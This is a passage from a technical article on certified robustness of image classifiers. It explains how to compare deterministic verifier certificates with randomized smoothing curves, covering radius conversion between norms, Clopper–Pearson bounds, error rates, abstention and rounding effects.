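The valid curve is therefore a staircase. It is 90% at r = 0, 80% for larger radii up to and including 0.1, 40% from there up to and including 0.2, and zero beyond that. The height of each step is the value at the next larger tested radius.

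Joining the points with straight lines could reverse a comparison. If a Lipschitz network certifies 50% of images at radius 0.15 and the verified network certifies 40%, the Lipschitz network is ahead, but it would appear to be behind if the line put the verified network at 60%. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the methods only at tested radii, or by running the verifier at 0.15 as well.

The same reasoning applies to individual images. If an image's query at radius 0.1 times out but its query at radius 0.2 succeeds, the image counts as certified at both radii. A refutation at 0.1 also rules out a certificate at 0.2, so the second query is unnecessary.

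Binary search can save a lot of computing time when there are many radii to test. With 15 radii, the researcher can test the middle one first, then continue with the larger radii after a proof or the smaller ones after a failure. This finds the largest certified radius on the list with four queries per image instead of 15.

### Finding a radius by bisection

Brau and colleagues note that, in theory, a complete verifier can produce a certified radius by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible radii. Suppose an image's true distance to the decision boundary is 0.3, and the search starts with the range from 0 to 1.

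| Query | Radius tested | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | refuted | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | proved | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | refuted | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | refuted | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | proved | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

After five queries, the certified radius is 0.28125, the lower end of the range. Ten queries would narrow the range to about 0.001. If a query times out, the search can treat it as a failure, and the resulting radius is still valid but may be smaller than necessary.

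Pfrommer and colleagues measured average times of 6.1 to 9.1 seconds per α,β-CROWN query on their four problems. Ten queries per image would take about 61 to 91 seconds, or 17 to 25 hours for 1,000 images. The formula for their feature-convex network takes 2 to 3 milliseconds per image, so 1,000 images would take at most three seconds.

The estimate for the verifier may be too low because bisection concentrates its queries near the true distance to the decision boundary. The margin there is close to zero, so the verifier needs very tight bounds to answer yes or no.

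Bisection is practical when each query is fast. Pfrommer and colleagues used it for the network built from ℓ∞ distances, and the whole search took 0.12 to 0.14 seconds per image. When the verifier is slow, it is usually better to test a few radii that matter for the application. A user who cares only about perturbations of up to 2/255 needs one query per image.

### The verifier's points in the 2023 comparison

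Pfrommer and colleagues did not connect the α,β-CROWN points because the verifier gives only a yes-or-no answer at each radius. This was the right choice, although the points do not show which images were refuted and which timed out.

The splitting stage had a limit of 30 seconds per query to keep its computing time comparable with that of other methods. The average query took 9.1 seconds for cats and dogs and 6.1 seconds for the digits, so at most about 30% and 20% of queries, respectively, can have reached the limit. Time-outs could therefore have lowered some points substantially, and a longer limit could only raise them.

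The verified networks were also at a disadvantage because of how they were trained. Pfrommer and colleagues trained each network against attacks up to a single ℓ∞ radius (0.3 for the digits, 0.1 for clothing and malware, and 2/255 for cats and dogs), but tested it at a range of radii in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

A network trained for one radius is at a disadvantage at others. Training at 2/255 penalises only the mistakes that an attack finds within that distance, so it does little to make the network resist larger perturbations. At much smaller radii, the network may have lost clean accuracy in exchange for robustness that the test does not require. Training for ℓ∞ attacks, which change every pixel slightly, also does not directly prepare a network for ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few pixels a lot.

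In the trial by Ladner and colleagues, the standard network trained for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.19%, so its certified accuracy cannot exceed 57.19% at any radius. The standard network trained for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at that radius. Testing only the 8/255 network at 2/255 would therefore understate the certified accuracy achievable at that radius by at least 8.85 percentage points.

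To draw a curve for one model, researchers have to test the same network at every radius. If they train a separate network for each radius, the points form a best-of-settings curve. For example, joining the clean accuracy of 83.54% to the certified accuracies of 66.04% at 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255 would wrongly suggest that one network achieves all three. The network that reaches 35.49% at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of only 57.19%.

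Despite these disadvantages, α,β-CROWN was the only method that rivalled the feature-convex network's ℓ1 certificates. It might have matched or beaten them with a longer time limit and networks trained for the tested norm and radii.

### Converting radii between norms

Methods can share a radius axis only if their radii use the same norm. α,β-CROWN and the feature-convex formula can work directly in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, which researchers must convert before comparing it with an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ radius.

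The conversion finds the largest region in the new norm that fits inside the certified region. The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ2 radius of r also certifies an ℓ1 radius of r. For ℓ∞, the worst-case perturbation changes all d input values by the same amount s, so its ℓ2 norm is s√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d.

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4.

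| Certified radius | In ℓ1 | In ℓ2 | In ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in ℓ1 | r | r/55.4 | r/3,072 |
| r in ℓ2 | r | r | r/55.4 |
| r in ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

In general, converting an ℓp radius to an ℓq radius requires no change if p is at least q. Otherwise, the radius must be multiplied by

d^(1/q − 1/p).

The appendix by Pfrommer and colleagues gives the factor as d^(1/p − 1/q), with the sign of the exponent reversed. That factor would turn an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 on CIFAR-10 into an ℓ∞ radius of about 24, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The reversed sign is probably a misprint and not an error in their calculations, because they describe converted ℓ2 radii as uncompetitive on large images, and the printed factor would have made those radii very large.

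Converted radii usually understate a method's robustness in the new norm. For example, if a linear classifier uses only one pixel, its distance to the decision boundary is the same in all three norms, because changing the other pixels has no effect. If its ℓ2 radius is 0.5, its true ℓ∞ radius is also 0.5, but the conversion gives 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009.

The loss is smaller for classifiers that use many pixels. A linear classifier with weights w and score s has an ℓ2 radius of s/‖w‖₂ and an ℓ∞ radius of s/‖w‖₁. If all the weights have the same size, the conversion is exact. If the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the true ℓ∞ radius is about 25% larger than the converted one. The understatement therefore depends on the classifier, so no single correction factor can remove it.

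The conversion also loses less when an attacker can change only a few features. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, attackers directly control only 14 to 27 features of the network traffic, so converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by 3.7 to 5.2, compared with 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Because the conversion is conservative, a method that wins with a converted radius does have higher certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues calculated that certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Their best smoothed classifier at that radius certified 68.2% of images and had a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The deterministic ℓ∞ methods in their comparison certified 50.0% to 63.6%, with clean accuracies of 64.1% to 70.2%.

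At 2/255, the smoothed classifier from 2019 has higher clean and certified accuracy than both 2026 networks. However, its certificates are probabilistic, and Salman and colleagues chose it from a set of models that included some trained with extra images. This comparison of particular classifiers does not isolate the effect of the certification method.

A loss after conversion is harder to interpret. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 by conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. Salman and colleagues' best smoothed classifiers certify about 25% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, compared with 35.49% for the standard 2026 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The 2026 network has the better ℓ∞ guarantee, but the smoothed classifiers may resist ℓ∞ perturbations on more images than the conversion can certify.

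## Radii that hold only with high probability

Even in the same norm, a smoothing curve and a verifier's points represent different guarantees. A verifier's proof holds with certainty, but a smoothing radius is estimated from a random sample of votes, and an unlucky sample can make it too large. The curve's height also depends on the number of votes and the accepted risk of such an error, which the plot doesn't show.

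### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues estimate the winning class's vote share, p_A, and turn it into a radius in four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower bound on that class's true vote share. The bound may be too high in at most a share α of all runs, and the usual choice is α = 0.001.
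4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

Step 3 uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k votes out of n, their lower bound is the true vote share at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α. For 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is 89.7%. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.632, compared with 0.641 if the true share were known to be 90%.

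The program guesses the top class from a separate first batch of copies because the bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. Suppose two classes each have a true share of 50%. A class chosen in advance gets a bound above one half in at most 0.1% of runs. If the program chose the winner after counting, that limit would double to 0.2%, because either class could get such a bound. The first batch can be small because the base classifier usually gives most of its votes to one class. If the guess is wrong, the guessed class usually has a true share below one half, and the program almost always abstains.

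### What the error rate covers

The error rate α applies to each certificate separately. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, we should expect up to ten certificates whose lower bound is too high. The chance that there are none could be as low as 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Most of these errors are tiny. For an image with a true share of 90% at σ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 or more in the radius would occur less than once in ten billion runs. A radius can also be correct even when the bound on the vote share is too high, because the smoothing formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier on a line that predicts class 2 in a short interval centred on the input and class 1 everywhere else. If 49% of the noisy samples fall in the interval, class 1 wins with 51% of the vote, and the formula certifies a radius of only 0.025σ. But moving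 the input away from the centre only reduces the votes for class 2, so the smoothed prediction stays the same however far the input moves.

Cohen and colleagues also derive a correction for the whole test set. Let c be the measured certified accuracy at one radius, m the number of test images and ρ the accepted chance that the correction fails. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

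[c − α − √(2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)] / (1 − α).

Subtracting α removes the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for more of them than expected. With α = ρ = 0.001, a measured certified accuracy of 50% becomes 49.8% for 10,000 images and 49.0% for 500. Cohen and colleagues tried the correction on 500 ImageNet images, found that the corrected and uncorrected curves almost overlapped, and left it out of their main results.

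The correction holds at one radius chosen in advance. To cover ten radii at once, we can divide ρ by ten, which increases the reduction for 10,000 images from 0.19 to 0.22 percentage points. Alternatively, we can certify each image with α = 10⁻⁷. All 10,000 certificates are then correct with probability at least 99.9%, so the curve is valid at every radius.

These corrections account only for the random noise. The choice of test images adds a standard error of 0.5 percentage points at a certified accuracy of 50%, even with 10,000 images. For most comparisons, this error matters more than the occasional false certificate.

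### Abstention and clean accuracy

At r = 0, a smoothing curve shows the fraction of images that the routine labels correctly without abstaining, which can be lower than the clean accuracy of the exact vote. With 100,000 copies, the routine abstains when the leading class gets less than about 50.5% of the votes. For example, it abstains when the leading class has 45% and no other class has more than 10%, although the exact vote would have a clear winner.

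Cohen and colleagues use a different routine to answer queries once a classifier is in use. It draws fewer copies, compares only the two most frequent classes, and abstains if the gap between them could plausibly be due to chance. It returns a class other than the exact vote's winner with probability at most α. The table shows its results on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
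|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Reducing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 cuts the time per prediction from 15 seconds to 0.15 seconds. Correct answers fall by four percentage points and wrong answers by seven, because the model abstains more often.

The certification results at the same noise level give a clean accuracy of 67%, two points below the best figure in the table, probably because certification requires a majority over all the other classes combined. This choice of routine could shift the match by two points when researchers match smoothing to a method that never abstains, so they should say which figure they used.

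### Predictions after an attack

A certificate applies to the exact vote, but a deployed system uses a sampled vote, which an attacker can disrupt within the certified radius. The two-class image with a 90% vote share has a certified radius of 0.632. If the base classifier is the worst case in the proof, moving the image by 0.6 lowers the share to about 53%. With 100 copies, the prediction routine abstains more than 99% of the time, whereas with 10,000 it almost always gives the right answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

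Repeated attempts add another risk. After a move of 0.63, the right class's share of the vote is about 51%, and each new draw of 100 copies has roughly a 0.02% chance of returning the wrong class. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about one in five. The certificate can still be correct, because the exact vote favours the right class.

### How the number of copies moves a curve

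More copies make the lower bound tighter, so the same classifier gets larger radii. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Votes needed to avoid abstaining | Radius with 90% of the votes | Radius with all the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 0.76σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 55.0% | 1.11σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 51.6% | 1.23σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 1.26σ | 3.81σ |

The last column follows from the lower bound for a unanimous vote, which is α^(1/n) for n copies. It gives the largest radius that the routine can return:

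maximum radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Cohen and colleagues point out that this limit makes a smoothing curve drop suddenly to zero. At σ = 0.25, the drop comes at a radius of 0.95 with 100,000 copies and at 0.80 with 10,000. Between those radii, one paper could report zero certified accuracy and another could report a positive value for the same network. A Lipschitz network's curve has no such limit, so a reader of a plot with both curves could mistake the drop for a weakness of the classifier.

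A radius calculated for 100,000 copies after drawing only 10,000 is only a projection, because it assumes that the vote shares would stay the same. Cohen and colleagues present a graph of such radii and label it as a projection. They always drew 100,000 copies and changed only the number they entered into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

A radius projected to more copies than were sampled is an estimate and not a certificate. Suppose an image has a true vote share of 99.98%, which supports a radius of 3.54σ. There is a 14% chance that all 10,000 sampled copies agree, and projecting that result to 100,000 unanimous votes would give a radius of 3.81σ, which is too large. When the vote is not close to unanimous, projecting from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the chance that the lower bound is too high from 0.1% to about 16%, because the safety margin shrinks to the size appropriate for 100,000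 votes while the sampling error is still that of 10,000.

### One class against the rest, or the top two

The radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) treats all the other classes as a single opponent. If p_B is the runner-up's vote share, the full theorem by Cohen and colleagues gives

radius = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

When the shares are known exactly, this top-two radius is never smaller than the one-against-the-rest radius. These are some values at σ = 0.5.

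| Leading class | Runner-up | One against the rest | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 45% | 10% | none | 0.29 |

Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler bound because most of the remaining votes usually went to one runner-up. Although the bound turns any problem into a two-class one, the label "binary certificate" is best avoided because it could also describe a verifier's yes-or-no answer.

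With sampled votes, the top-two radius also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) divides α by the number of classes so that the bounds for all classes hold simultaneously. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each bound has an error rate of one in a million. With 10,000 unanimous votes, this correction lowers the maximum radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

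They reduce this loss by grouping classes. A small first sample identifies the leader and the runner-up, and all the other classes form one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, the program removes the group's largest class, repeating until the group is no longer ahead. Suppose the first 100 votes are 55 for cat, 20 for dog, 10 for fox, 8 for wolf and 7 for other animals. The group starts with 25 votes, more than dog's 20, so the program removes fox, which leaves 15. It then needs only four bounds (for cat, dog, fox and the group) instead of 1,000, because an upper bound on the group's total share also limits every class inside it.

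In the ImageNet tests, this method usually needed three to five bounds. With three, the maximum radius for 10,000 copies is 3.16σ. The one-against-the-rest method did better than the ordinary top-two method at low noise, when most votes went to one class, but worse at high noise. Grouping came close to the better of the two at both low and high noise, and sometimes beat both at noise levels in between.

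Delattre and colleagues also argue that earlier work was wrong to divide α by two. They are right if the bounds for all classes must hold at once. But once separate copies have fixed the leading class, a certificate needs only that class's lower bound and the true runner-up's upper bound to be correct. Using the highest upper bound among the other classes can only make the radius smaller, so an error rate of α/2 for each bound is enough. This argument doesn't apply if the same votes also choose the leader.

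### Does a 0.1% error rate rule out smoothing?

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. They add that a lower rate would require many more noisy copies. Readers can check the second claim against the table, which shows how the radius changes with α when the number of copies stays at 100,000.

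| α | Radius with 90% of the votes | Radius with all the votes |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.26σ | 3.81σ |
| One in a million | 1.26σ | 3.64σ |
| One in a billion | 1.25σ | 3.53σ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.24σ | 3.39σ |

Cutting α, the allowed failure probability, from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the maximum radius by less than 5%, and reduces the radius by less than 1% when 90% of the noisy copies are assigned the predicted class. Doubling the number of copies from 100,000 to 200,000 restores the maximum exactly. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

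A system that issues a billion certificates could use α = 10⁻¹⁵ and keep the total chance of any false certificate below one in a million. A programming error is then probably more likely to cause a false certificate than sampling is. The flawed certifier for Lipschitz networks described earlier issued false certificates even though its method involved no sampling.

Hu and colleagues describe the danger as certifying adversarial examples by mistake. Removing the random error would not solve that problem, because even a correct certificate can apply to an adversarial example, as Cullen and colleagues point out.

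Their objection to the computing time is stronger. Hu and colleagues say that most evaluations have covered at most 1,000 images because each image needs thousands of forward passes. Cohen and colleagues did certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which at 15 seconds each takes about 42 hours on one GPU. They certified only 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At 110 seconds each, the full set would have taken about 64 days.

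Even with a small α for the certificate, the randomness of deployed predictions remains a problem because an attacker can still force abstentions or try repeatedly. The prediction routine therefore needs enough noisy copies of each input and a small α of its own. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise. No choice of α will satisfy a rule or contract that demands certainty.

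### Both certificates on the same network

Comparisons between smoothing and Lipschitz networks usually change the network as well as the certificate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* reports one such comparison and another that keeps the network the same. Its networks label every pixel of an image, and its main measure is the share of pixels whose label is both correct and certified at a given ℓ2 radius. Abstentions count as errors.

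The table shows results for different networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

| Radius | Certificate | Forward passes | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 84.8% |

Smoothing took about a minute per image and the Lipschitz network about 0.1 seconds. The smoothing results come from 100 images and the Lipschitz results from the whole test set, so the narrow gap at a radius of 0.1 is weak evidence that either method is better.

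Here α = 0.001 covers all the labels in an image, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' routine it covers a single label. A 1024 × 1024 image has about a million pixels, so a 0.1% error rate for each pixel could produce a thousand false certificates. Avoiding them requires a much stricter test for each pixel. With 60 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies only about 0.55σ, so a radius of 0.17 needs a noise level of at least 0.31. The best level tested for that case was 0.4, and this much noise probably explains much of the low accuracy of 38.9%. With 120 copies, the best level was 0.2.

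In these results, smoothing may win because of its certificate or because its network is more accurate. To separate the two explanations, the second experiment applied both certificates to one Lipschitz network, using 128 × 128 pet images, a radius of 0.1 and α = 0.01. The noise level was tuned separately for each number of copies. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies to beat the Lipschitz certificate, which made it about 2,000 times slower.

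Smoothing loses much of its radius to the safety margin when it uses few copies. With more copies, it can benefit from measuring how the network behaves near the image, while the Lipschitz constant covers the steepest behaviour anywhere. The Lipschitz calculation is also pessimistic because it lets an attacker combine changes to the pixels' scores that no real change to the image could produce. The crossing point of 1,000 copies is specific to this network and radius, and a network trained to tolerate noise might reach it with fewer copies.

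### Estimated radii and weaker guarantees

Delattre and colleagues also propose a larger smoothing radius that uses the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. The ordinary proof allows for a base classifier that switches abruptly from one class to another. If its class probabilities can change only gradually, that worst case is impossible and the certified radius can be larger.

A valid certificate would need an upper bound on how fast the probabilities change. Delattre and colleagues instead search for the steepest slope near an image, which doesn't prove a bound because the search may miss a steeper one. For a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.25, the steepest slope it found was 25, while multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10¹², which is too large to be useful. They say the curve based on this search is an approximation, meant to help explain why smoothed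 classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest.

Other methods could guarantee a radius only for a share of a population. If a method's radii are correct for 99% of images, all the errors could fall on one rare type, such as photographs taken at night, and repeating the calculation would not correct them. With ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% limit on the chance of an incorrect radius applies to each image separately. This difference matters for security because an attacker can choose the images on which a method fails.

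| Source of the radius | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz network or verifier | The answer for this image is stable within the radius |
| Smoothing with the votes that were drawn | The same for the exact vote, with an error rate of at most α |
| Guarantee for a population | The radii are correct for a stated share of images |
| Projected votes or an estimated Lipschitz constant | Nothing, unless a separate proof limits the error |

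A network trained to predict radii, or a formula that approximates them, also belongs in the last row. Researchers can use such estimates to choose settings quickly, but they should not call the result certified accuracy.

### Rounding errors

Deterministic certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a number format whose neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If a program also certified images in this format, scores of 0.7012 and 0.7010 would round to 0.7031 and 0.6992. The margin would grow from 0.0002 to 0.0039, making the reported radius about 20 times too large. The absolute error is small here, but errors can accumulate over many layers.

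Rounding can also make the Lipschitz constant wrong. LipNeXt relies on orthogonal matrices, but its fast training updates make them slightly non-orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues restore orthogonality after each pass through the training data. If 64 successive matrices each stretched some input by 0.1% too much, the constant could reach 1.001^64, or about 1.07. Certifying with a constant of 1 would then overstate the radii by up to 7%. To avoid this, a certifier can compute a safe upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, use higher precision, and round the final radius down.

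Smoothing is also vulnerable to rounding errors. Its proof assumes continuous Gaussian noise, but a computer adds rounded noise to a rounded image. In principle, a base classifier could use the last digits of the result to distinguish two images that would be nearly indistinguishable under continuous noise. The error rate α covers only sampling error, so it does not account for this problem.

### Labelling a mixed plot

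Cohen and colleagues give a good example of a labelled comparison. They plot smoothing beside a deterministic method by Wong and colleagues, and state in the caption that the deterministic guarantee is certain while the smoothing guarantee holds with high probability. The plot shows the deterministic method at three trade-off settings, and smoothing with the same small type of network and with a larger one. The larger smoothed network outperforms the deterministic method at every radius, and the small one does so at all but the smallest radii, so network size alone does not explain the result.

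For this comparison, Cohen and colleagues divided pixel values by 0.225 before adding noise, to match the existing networks, so a radius of 1 on their scale is 0.225 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. They warn that these radii are not comparable with the others in their paper.

Pfrommer and colleagues also plot deterministic certificates beside smoothing, and mention the randomness and cost of smoothing among its drawbacks. In any plot of this kind, the label of a smoothing curve should state the number of copies drawn, the error rate and what it covers, the type of bound, and the treatment of abstentions. A mark at the maximum radius would show where the sampling limit ends the curve. For deterministic curves, the caption should state the numerical precision and whether the program allows for rounding. A complete label for one smoothing curve could read:

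> These results use Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5. Certification used 100,000 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images, with an error rate of 0.1% per image, and compared one class against the rest. Abstentions count as errors. Radii are ℓ2 distances for pixel values from 0 to 1, and the maximum possible radius is 1.91.
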